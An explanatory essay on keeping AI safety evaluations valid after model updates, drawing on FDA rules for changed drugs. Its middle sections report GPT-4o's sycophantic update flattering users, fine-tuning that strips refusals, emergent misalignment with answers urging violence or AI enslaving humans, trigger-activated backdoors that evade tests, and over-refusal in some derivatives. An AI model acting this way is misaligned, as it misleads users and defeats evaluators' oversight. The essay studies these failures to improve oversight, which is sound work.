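# Keeping AI safety evaluations valid after model updates: what drug and device regulation suggests

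## What a pre-deployment evaluation covers, and why it is compared with drug approval

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a specific AI model, before its release, for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. These evaluations cover general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that write text and computer code and carry out tasks for users. Developers keep changing these models after release, so the model people use becomes increasingly different from the one evaluators tested. Makers of drugs and medical devices also change their products after approval, and their regulators have decades of experience deciding which changes need a new review. Since about 2017, several scholars, company heads and officials have proposed that governments approve AI models roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines.

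### What evaluators test, and what the result applies to

Capability tests measure what a model can do when a determined user pushes it, such as breaking into a computer network or giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Behaviour tests examine what the model tends to do unprompted, such as misleading its user or exceeding its permissions. Safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to get past the refusals and filters meant to block dangerous capabilities. How much one result matters depends on the others. A developer may release a model that knows a good deal about pathogens because its safeguards held up in testing, and the case for release then depends on those safeguards staying as they were.

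*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) illustrates pre-deployment evaluation with a hypothetical coding assistant. Evaluators check whether it will write malware, how far it can help someone exploit known software flaws, and whether the code it produces is secure by default. To test for biological weapons risks, experts give a model increasingly sophisticated requests and measure how much dangerous information it returns. This kind of adversarial testing is called red teaming.

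Developers test their own models, and some also let outsiders test them. In the United States the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public, and had just announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Those agreements also provide for assessment after release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work.

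According to the Oxford post, an institute receives a model, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model or holds it back. The report describes what users get only because the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine its answers, do not change between the test and the release. The report no longer applies after the next update, and outsiders may not notice, since companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

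Frozen weights are not enough, though. Testers run a model with particular instructions, particular tools and a particular allowance of computing power, and their result belongs to that configuration as well as to that version. The main ways in which a released model changes, and the findings that each change puts in doubt, are these:

| Change | What it alters | Findings it can undermine |
|---|---|---|
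| Retraining by the developer | The weights | Potentially all of them: the model may gain abilities, and it may also lose habits of refusal |
| Safeguard patch | A filter around the model, or the training behind its refusals | Safeguard findings, for better or worse: a fix for one attack can leave an opening for another |
| System prompt edit | The standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | Behaviour findings, including how readily the model refuses or flatters |
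| New tools, such as web access or the ability to run code | What the model can act on | Capability findings, because a model that could only describe an attack may now be able to attempt it; also behaviour, in situations that nobody tested |
| More computing power per answer | How long the model can work on a problem | Capability findings: tasks that defeated it during testing may come within reach |
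| Fine-tuning by a customer, meaning further training on a smaller, more specific set of data | The weights of the customer's version | Safeguard findings above all, and capability findings in the customer's own field |

New instructions, new tools and extra computing power don't change a model's weights, so a regulator who only checked that the weights on sale matched those in the laboratory would miss them. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) makes the same point about scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and work in steps. Scaffolding can change a model's risk without any retraining.

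When the weights do change, a model can lose some of its safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that what a model learned about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so new learning can overwrite it. Suppose the coding assistant learned continuously from user satisfaction. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant would gradually refuse less, even without an attacker. This example is hypothetical, and in January 2026 the post described continual learning at scale as still some way off for the most advanced models. But ordinary fine-tuning is already common, and experiments have found that it can weaken safeguards.

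### Approving a product and approving a change

The FDA oversees drugs, vaccines, medical devices and much of the food supply in the United States, with a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes the agency's history as a series of public scandals. Journalists exposed dangerous ingredients in patent medicines, and Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. After an elixir of sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, a 1938 law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects, which led Congress in 1962 to require proof that drugs were effective as well as safe.

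A company with a new drug tests it on animals and then on people, in successive trials that the FDA can follow as they proceed. It submits the results in a very large dossier, and the agency decides whether the drug may go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, which they define by the regulator's power to require tests and to veto the product based on the results. The FDA can dictate how companies run their trials because no company can sell a drug without the results. Companies also make most of their money from their newest products, so even a profitable firm has reason to behave well toward a regulator that will soon judge its next drug.

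A company that changes an approved product, for example by moving drug production to another factory or redesigning a device component, does not repeat the whole programme of trials. If the change is significant enough, the company files a supplement, which is an application to change an already approved drug or device. It has to establish comparability, meaning that the changed product matches the tested one closely enough for the old evidence to apply. FDA reviewers then judge how the product differs from the earlier version, which serves as the baseline, instead of judging the whole product as they would a new one. Smaller changes can go ahead without permission in advance.

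Public debate about an "FDA for AI" focuses almost entirely on approving new products. AI Now contrasts AI systems, which vary, with a drug, "which is a fixed object". That description is fair for a drug's molecule but less so for the tablet, whose factory, equipment and ingredients can all change while it is on the market, and even less so for a medical device such as a pacemaker.

### Who wants drug-style approval for AI

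Andrew Tutt made an early case for the comparison in *An FDA for Algorithms*. Carpenter (2024) dates Tutt's paper to 2017 in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft of the later paper with Ezell. Tutt argued that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms because it is hard to tell from either one's design what it will do. He also argued that the FDA's history offered a way to learn from crises without repeating them. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell also took the FDA as a model for overseeing algorithms. They added that a regulator would need distinct triggers for when and how strictly to review, because not all code needs close attention. Few later proposals took up this point.

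The idea reached a wide public at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment and audits by independent experts. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the industry, asked at the same hearing for an "FDA-like regulatory regime". In October 2026 the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton made a similar proposal, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Hinton argued that a drug maker must convince the FDA before selling a drug, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement.

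Approval regulation attracts most of these people because it puts the burden of proof on the maker, who has to make the case that a product is safe before anyone is exposed to it. Under ordinary law, a regulator or a victim has to show that the product did harm. AI Now also values the knowledge that approval regulation produces. Companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until an agency required evidence before the drugs could be sold, and AI developers may be in much the same position today.

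In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which models would reach the public only after proof of safety, "just like an FDA drug". The order that President Trump signed in June is much milder. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, and they may decline. Under a clause reproduced in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* interprets the text as forbidding the FDA approach, but the clause is narrower than that, and Congress could still create such a requirement.

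David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told a G20 meeting in September 2026 that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster. He said that new medicines take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months, so the models would pile up in a queue (IANS, *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20*, 2026). His objection to years of review for every release is hard to answer, but it assumes that each release is equivalent to a new drug. Many releases are closer to a changed version of an existing drug, which the FDA does not review from scratch.

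### Where the comparison fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell raise doubts about copying the FDA for AI. They identify four ways in which AI does not meet the conditions that make drug approval workable. Their doubts carry some weight because Carpenter has spent much of a career studying the agency.

A regulator needs a clearly defined product to approve. For a drug, that is the molecule, even more than the company that makes it. Many parties handle an AI model, and any of them can fine-tune it or build scaffolding around it, which leaves a regulator unsure what counts as a "new" model. Even a freshly trained model may be so similar to an existing one that it hardly counts as new. Having many variants also makes evidence harder to combine. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule or received the same hip implant. If reports of harm come from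 dozens of variants of a model, someone has to work out how far a finding about one variant applies to the rest.

Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, is a standard concern that doctors can measure, and trials are large enough to estimate its probability. For AI, the probabilities are mostly unknown, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and some possible harms may be ones nobody has imagined yet. Red teaming helps only partly, because testers try the scenarios they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in testing than in use.

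A drug mostly harms only the people who take it, and a drug that fails its trials can be left unused. An AI model that fails its evaluation can still be stolen and copied, and a dangerous model released in a country with lax rules can cause harm in any other country. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common rules across countries matter far more for AI than for medicine. They also ask whether approval should be required earlier than release, for example before a large training run.

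Finally, responsibility for an AI model's safety is divided. The companies that deploy a model often did not build it, yet they make decisions that affect its risk, such as what monitoring to run. They tend to lack the expertise to test it thoroughly and the developer's private information about how it works. Medicine also has a gap between maker and user, but doctors act as intermediaries and are accountable to their profession and the courts. AI has only the beginnings of a similar system.

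Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks the greatest obstacles. For the narrower problem of updates, the difficulty of defining the product seems more pressing. Even with imperfect tests, an evaluator can run them again after an update, but only if someone has decided that the update counts as a change.

Neither author thinks the obstacles are permanent. They argue that regulators can learn by experiment, as the FDA did. For the first three decades of federal drug regulation, the government could only inspect drugs and remove them once they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the science of clinical trials and the rules that depended on it took decades more to mature. Regulators could learn what a stricter system for AI would need by first giving developers lighter duties, such as registration and reporting. Experiments among countries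 need not end in a race to the bottom either, since European drug regulation began looser than American regulation and moved towards it.

The record supports Carpenter and Ezell's point about learning, but the lessons behind the 1938 and 1962 drug laws came from deaths and birth defects. The two concede that this way of learning has a limit, since the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from, which argues for being strict from the start. Their paper also shows a risk in releasing first and studying later. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments to further research attached to drugs the FDA approved in 2008.

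### Where to put the gate

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is the most favourable to the comparison. Its *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, compares foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) with the FDA's Class III, the riskiest medical devices. It finds the models at least as complex and their risks potentially as severe. It therefore recommends requiring approval for the foundation model itself, because risks multiply as others build on it, and separate approval for high-risk applications. Developers would have to document the modifications they plan or can foresee, an unusually direct acknowledgement that the approved model will change. The institute concedes that compliance could cost enough to favour large companies, and that a process designed for devices with one narrow purpose may miss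 a model's unexpected abilities.

After a meeting of specialists on drugs and AI, AI Now reached nearly the opposite view on where approval should be required. It does not endorse a new agency, and many participants concluded that AI does not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form". AI Now argues that FDA-style approval works best for applications, where a reviewer can test whether a product does a stated job safely. Nobody can list all the uses of a foundation model in advance, and for those models AI Now would rather borrow from financial regulation.

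The disagreement is about whether a test can be very informative before the model's use is known, and updates cause problems for both positions. If the foundation model is reviewed, customers fine-tune it afterward, and the review doesn't cover their changes. If only applications are reviewed, one update to the underlying model changes every product built on it, and each reviewer would have to learn of the update and respond.

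AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute both worry about capture, in which a reviewer's judgement or rules come to favour the companies under review. This can happen without bribery. AI Now describes lobbying, staff who hope for their next job in the industry, consultants who work for both sides, and dependence on industry money; the FDA itself collects fees from the companies whose products it reviews. AI auditors face a further conflict because they may have to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products. Developers also have leverage because they control access to their models. CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers, and the Oxford post claims, without offering evidence, that a government institute will say nothing to make a developer unhappy. The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless wants mandatory industry fees to keep regulators and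 outside evaluators independent, while AI Now regards the FDA's fees as a weakness.

This raises two practical questions. When should a changed model go back to the evaluators, and which changes can a developer make without asking? And who should pay for the testing, if the companies that can best afford it also have the most to lose from a bad result?

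## What updates and fine-tuning do to safety test results

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please its users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The company later explained which tests the update had passed and why none of them stopped it.

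### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each involved a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

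Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can learn to give such answers.

The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down among their measures, and the new training had rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up.

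Some of the experts who test each model by hand reported that GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process had no test for it. When it had to choose, OpenAI relied on its good quantitative results despite a few testers' unease.

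The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could move that quickly because it runs the model on its own servers and still had the old version. A developer can't recall weights it has published for anyone to download.

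OpenAI then promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

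These are a company's promises about itself. OpenAI's account also gives no sycophancy scores for the old and new versions, so an outsider can't tell how large the change was. But it shows a developer misjudging how much its own update would matter, which is a reason to doubt any rule that lets developers decide which updates are minor.

### What changelogs can reveal

One incident can't show how common risky updates are. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* reports a broader study by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Its researchers analysed 143 changelogs, the notes in which developers list what they have changed, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. They sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk, roughly the potential for large-scale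 harm, in the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. By this measure, 61.1% of updates could raise systemic risk, while 4.8% concentrated on improving safety and security.

The 61.1% figure counts updates that could raise risk, so it supports the claim that most updates are of a kind worth examining. It doesn't estimate how many made a model more dangerous, which would take tests of each model before and after the update. The researchers classed each update by the kind of change it made, and a kind of change can be linked to risk even if a particular example is harmless. The updates they think deserve a full risk assessment include longer outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search for Mistral's chatbot and a Gemini app for iPhones. Longer outputs might help a criminal or might only make reports longer. The iPhone app let more people reach Gemini without necessarily changing the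 model.

Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of changelogs out of 143, so the researchers must have counted something else, perhaps the separate changes within each changelog.

In the study's one direct measurement, updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their first releases. A capability test from launch day can therefore understate what a model of the same name can do a few months later.

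A changelog contains only what the developer chose to publish. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for the April update had too little information about the changes. CNN later reported that when a user said they had stopped taking their medication and had a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." Someone classifying the update from its release notes would have had little reason to expect that reply.

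### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Customers change models too, and researchers can study this more easily because they can do the fine-tuning themselves. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two fairly small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two widely used collections of general questions and answers. Each training set had 14,624 pairs and excluded anything related to safety. The researchers trained each model on each set five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. They saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. With a further experiment, this gave them 150 versions to test.

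The researchers tested these versions on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark. A separate language model judged whether each answer substantially helped with the request. Each model's harmfulness score was the share of requests it fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised the score substantially for both models and both datasets, although nothing in the data encouraged harm.

In the further experiment, the researchers had the Llama model answer the training questions and then trained it on its own answers. The score rose far less than with human-written answers, and with Dolly it fell at first. So the damage seems to come mainly from the new content or format of the data, rather than from the training process. That fits the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's explanation that new learning overwrites old.

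The scores were also unstable. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model's harmfulness could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, even with the same data and settings. Repeated tests of one unchanged model also gave different scores, because models usually choose their words partly at random. These scores generally varied more after fine-tuning. One fine-tuned Llama model, given the same request for abuse about foreign students twice, rebuked the user once and wrote the abuse the other time.

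GPT-4o-mini's harmfulness score, by contrast, went down when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's paid service. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures to customers' fine-tuning, and the service's log included a reference to a safety evaluation. If so, a developer that keeps control of its weights can protect customers from some of these losses, though outsiders can't see how.

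Laboratory fine-tunes may not resemble the models that people download, so Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and compared them with Meta's safety-trained version. The eight derivatives scored on average 4.9 points lower on a 100-point safety scale. However, one of the eight is the raw model from before Meta's instruction training, which isn't a fine-tune in the usual sense. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and a single model accounts for most of that. Another model gained 6.2 points. A version whose name indicates that someone had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, so either the removal worked badly or the tests mostly missed it. Derivatives of a Qwen model from Alibaba showed no average loss of safety. Their main problem was refusing too many harmless requests.

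The authors also picked models with good documentation, so these averages are weak evidence of how often public fine-tunes lose safety. But the audit shows that the direction of the change is hard to guess without testing.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can affect more than whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving violent advice and claiming that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

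Betley and colleagues measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers and excluded incoherent ones. The original model gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, and the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave them 20% of the time. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues think the model learns from the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

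These models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a developer who reran only a refusal benchmark after an update could easily conclude that the update had not affected safety. Test format also matters. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in a code-like template, misaligned answers became more common and appeared in models that had seemed fine before. Fine-tuning can also produce a model that misbehaves only when a trigger, such as a certain word, is present, and a test without that trigger would miss the misbehavior.

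Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, and finds it mainly in very large ones. Models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, after experiments on a smaller Qwen coding model. The two groups tested different models, so both may be right about the models they tested.

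*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the misalignment but describes it as brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

I would not read any of this as showing that ordinary updates commonly turn models hostile.

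Most of the studies used at least partly synthetic data, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict harm in practical use. The finding is more useful as a warning about test coverage, because training a model on one subject can damage its behavior on very different ones.

### Did the model change, or only the score?

A lower safety score after an update can mean that the model got worse or that the test is too noisy to give the same result twice. A worked example with invented numbers shows how hard it can be to tell which.

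Suppose evaluators put 440 harmful requests, as many as SORRY-Bench has, to a model before and after an update, and take one answer to each:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 396 of 440 | 383 of 440 |
| Refusal rate | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 87.2% to 92.8% | 83.9% to 90.2% |

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. For a rate p measured on n requests, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Here the standard errors are 1.43 and 1.60 points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.43² + 1.60²), or about 2.15 points, which gives the fall of 3.0 points a margin of error of 4.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 1.3.

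The evaluators therefore can't say that the model got worse. But it fulfilled 57 harmful requests, up from 44, and a real increase of 30% would matter a good deal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 87%, they would need to test each version on roughly 1,800 requests.

Evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same 440 requests by comparing the two versions' answers one by one. Suppose the new version fulfilled 15 requests that the old one had refused, and refused 2 that the old one had fulfilled. The net change is 13 requests, but the interval for the fall in the refusal rate narrows to between 1.1 and 4.8 points, which rules out chance fairly well. If instead 43 answers changed for the worse and 30 for the better, the net change is the same, but the interval runs from a fall of 6.8 points to a rise of 0.8. A model whose answers vary a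 lot from run to run will produce many changes in both directions, so evaluators should also run each version several times.

Failing to find a difference doesn't establish comparability. If it did, a developer could pass by running a small, noisy test. Evaluators could instead set in advance the largest fall they would accept, say 5 points, and require the whole interval to stay within it. The original comparison would then fail, because its interval includes a fall of 7.2 points. The case with 15 and 2 reversals would pass, even though that model has almost certainly got slightly worse. This rule gives developers a reason to pay for larger, less noisy tests.

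These intervals cover only chance variation in a sample of requests and answers, not the variation between training runs that Fraser and colleagues found. The gap between 0.73 and 0.82 is larger than chance would usually produce with 440 requests, so the two runs probably created models that differed in safety. A good result for one model doesn't carry over to the other, even though both runs used the same training recipe.

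A larger sample also won't fix a judge that makes systematic mistakes. The same Canadian group examined this problem in a second paper, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 requests from four sets of safety questions. One automated judge flagged harmful content, and another decided whether the model had complied with the request.

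The results depended heavily on these choices. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another of the four sets. For the smallest Llama model, the two judges' scores often moved in opposite directions as training went on, with harmful content falling while compliance rose. Both judges could be right, because a model can comply with a harmful request and still write something harmless.

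Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent damage to safety was a loss of ability that the judge had mislabelled. The judge rated 27% of the smaller Qwen model's answers unsafe before any fine-tuning, 8.5% after training on mathematics, and 49% after training on multiple-choice science questions. But the science training had taught the Qwen models to reply with a single letter, even to safety questions, and the judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Testing ten times as many requests would have made the evaluators more confident in the wrong result without correcting it.

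The group also tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. Its effect differed between models, so a safety fix needs testing on the model it will be applied to. SafeLoRA generally made the Llama models safer but somewhat less accurate. With the larger Qwen model trained on science questions, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave harmful answers to 9.7% of requests, compared with 5.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

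Research on emergent misalignment has had similar trouble, because sampling many answers to eight questions gives a precise result for those questions but leaves the rest of the model's behaviour untested. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a 3,202-item benchmark covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They compare each fine-tuned model with its own baseline on the same items, use two judges from different model families, and measure coherence and ability separately. For 12 of their 13 training sets, they also train a control model on the same prompts with good answers. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, they consider its rate too noisy to use.

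Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. An update could therefore make deception worse and another behaviour better without changing the average. To catch this, evaluators need to report each behaviour separately and include enough test items for each.

All this testing is expensive, so it would help to know in advance which changes are likely to matter. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered this problem for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. One option is to test the original and modified models and compare their abilities or individual answers. A cheaper option is to use a proxy, such as the amount of data or computing power used in the modification. Rules on when to retest could use either,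 but experiments must first show that the proxy predicts changes in behaviour.

Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt one will appear soon. Betley and colleagues' experiments on insecure code show why the amount alone is a poor guide. Their secure and insecure training sets contained the same 6,000 coding tasks, so they would count as the same change under a rule based on the quantity of data.

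## Drugs: which manufacturing changes need approval first

Drug companies often change how they make an approved drug, such as by using larger mixers or replacing one inactive ingredient with another. The FDA sorts these changes by their potential to make the drug worse. A company has to wait for approval for the riskiest changes. For the rest, it notifies the FDA or includes the change in a yearly report.

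### Four routes for a changed drug

Two regulations in the eCFR, the US government's online copy of its rules, set up this system. *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* covers most drugs (an NDA is a new drug application), and *§ 601.12 Changes to an approved application* covers biological products, such as proteins that living cells produce. Under both, the route depends on a change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as far as these affect safety or effectiveness.

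| Route | Potential for harm | Example | When the company may sell the changed drug | FDA's review goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial | Growing a protein drug in a new cell line | After the FDA approves the supplement | 4 months |
| 30-day notice | Moderate | Finishing a protein drug in larger batches on different equipment | 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement, unless it objects | 6 months |
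| Notice at distribution | Moderate, in categories the FDA has designated | Adding a quality test | As soon as the FDA receives the supplement | 6 months |
| Annual report | Minimal | Removing an ingredient that only adds colour | At once | No supplement to review |

The company first decides which category a manufacturing change falls into. It must assess the effects of every change before selling the changed drug, even if the change goes only into the annual report. For biological products, it must also show through laboratory or other studies that the change does no harm. When a company gives 30 days' notice, the FDA can reply within that time that information is missing or that the change needs prior approval.

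The FDA doesn't make that check before a drug with an annual-report change goes on sale. A company that underestimates a change, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 model update, could therefore sell the altered drug for months before the FDA heard about it. To make such errors less likely, the regulations list examples under each route. For biological products, the FDA can also require a company that repeatedly breaks the rules on changes to seek prior approval for every change.

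Whether a change needs approval first also depends on its direction. A company may strengthen a warning on a drug's label as soon as it notifies the FDA, but it needs approval first for most other label changes. The purpose of an AI safeguard patch is weak evidence of its effect, because safety fixes can make a model less safe, as SafeLoRA did with one Qwen model. That is a reason not to let such patches skip prior approval.

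The FDA aims to meet the review times in the table for 90% of supplements. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that the agency has proposed keeping these goals for 2028 to 2032. For fiscal year 2024, the FDA met all ten of its drug review goals, which cover new drugs as well as changes. At the end of September 2025, it was meeting eight of the ten for fiscal year 2025.

The FDA's review goal is longer for the less risky changes because the company can already sell the changed drug while it waits. If the company gives 30 days' notice, the drug may be on sale for about five months before the FDA finishes its review. If the FDA then disapproves the change, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug, but patients will already have taken some of it.

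For AI models, a four-month review could still create the kind of queue David Sacks warned about, but the other routes delay a change by 30 days or not at all.

### A tenfold line for tablets

Companies and regulators can disagree about whether a potential for harm is "moderate" or "substantial", so the FDA also publishes more specific guidance. Its *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes* (1995), usually called SUPAC, covers ordinary tablets and capsules. The FDA based it on a workshop with industry scientists and on university research into how companies make tablets and how the body absorbs drugs. The tiers came from this work. According to the FDA's *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry* (2026), Congress wrote the approach into law in 1997, and the FDA issued the matching regulation for most drugs in 2004.

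SUPAC's clearest numerical threshold is for batch size. Before approval, a company tests a pilot batch of its drug, generally at least 100,000 tablets. It can later make batches up to ten times as large and note the change in its annual report. It puts one batch into long-term storage to check that the tablets remain stable, and otherwise runs only its normal quality tests.

If a company makes batches more than ten times the size of its pilot batch, it has to file a supplement, though it can start selling the tablets as soon as it files. It also has to store one batch for three months in conditions that speed up ageing, and measure how quickly the new tablets dissolve. For a pilot batch of 100,000 tablets, a batch of a million only has to be reported in the annual report, while a batch of 1.1 million needs the supplement and tests. The company always counts from the pilot batch, so it can't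 avoid the supplement by growing tenfold twice.

To compare dissolution, the company puts at least 12 tablets of each version in liquid and records the percentage dissolved at 15, 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes, or until the figure levels off. It can then calculate a similarity factor:

f₂ = 50 × log₁₀(100 ÷ √(1 + D))

D is the average of the squared differences between the old and new percentages at each time. Identical results give a score of 100. If the versions differ by 5 percentage points at every time, D is 25 and the score is about 65. A constant difference of 10 points gives a score of almost exactly 50, the lowest the FDA treats as a sign of similarity.

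Crossing the tenfold line therefore triggers a test, but is little evidence of harm by itself. A large batch may be fine, but powder can mix differently in a bigger machine, and the dissolution test can detect some of the effects. The line applies only if the company keeps the same formula, procedures and type of equipment. A company that switches to equipment of a different design needs prior approval, whatever the batch size.

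SUPAC has similar limits for inactive ingredients. Suppose a company increases a tablet's lactose by 2.5% of the tablet's weight and reduces its cellulose by the same amount. The FDA adds the two changes for a total of 5%, the largest change a company can leave to its annual report. If the company later repeats the step, the total reaches 10% and the new formula needs prior approval. The FDA measures from the approved formula because a series of small changes could otherwise add up to a tablet very different from the one it reviewed. AI developers could evade a trigger with small updates if a regulator compared each model only with the previous version.

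SUPAC calls for a test in people for changes beyond 10%. Volunteers fast overnight and take one version of the drug, then take the other later, and researchers compare the drug levels in their blood. The drug passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within set limits. AI evaluators could apply the same rule to refusal rates. The FDA may waive the human study if the company has already shown that laboratory results predict absorption in the body.

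The limits are tighter for drugs such as warfarin and lithium, whose helpful and harmful doses are close together. For these drugs, any change beyond the annual-report range requires the human study. The same change can therefore require very different evidence depending on how much harm a small error could do.

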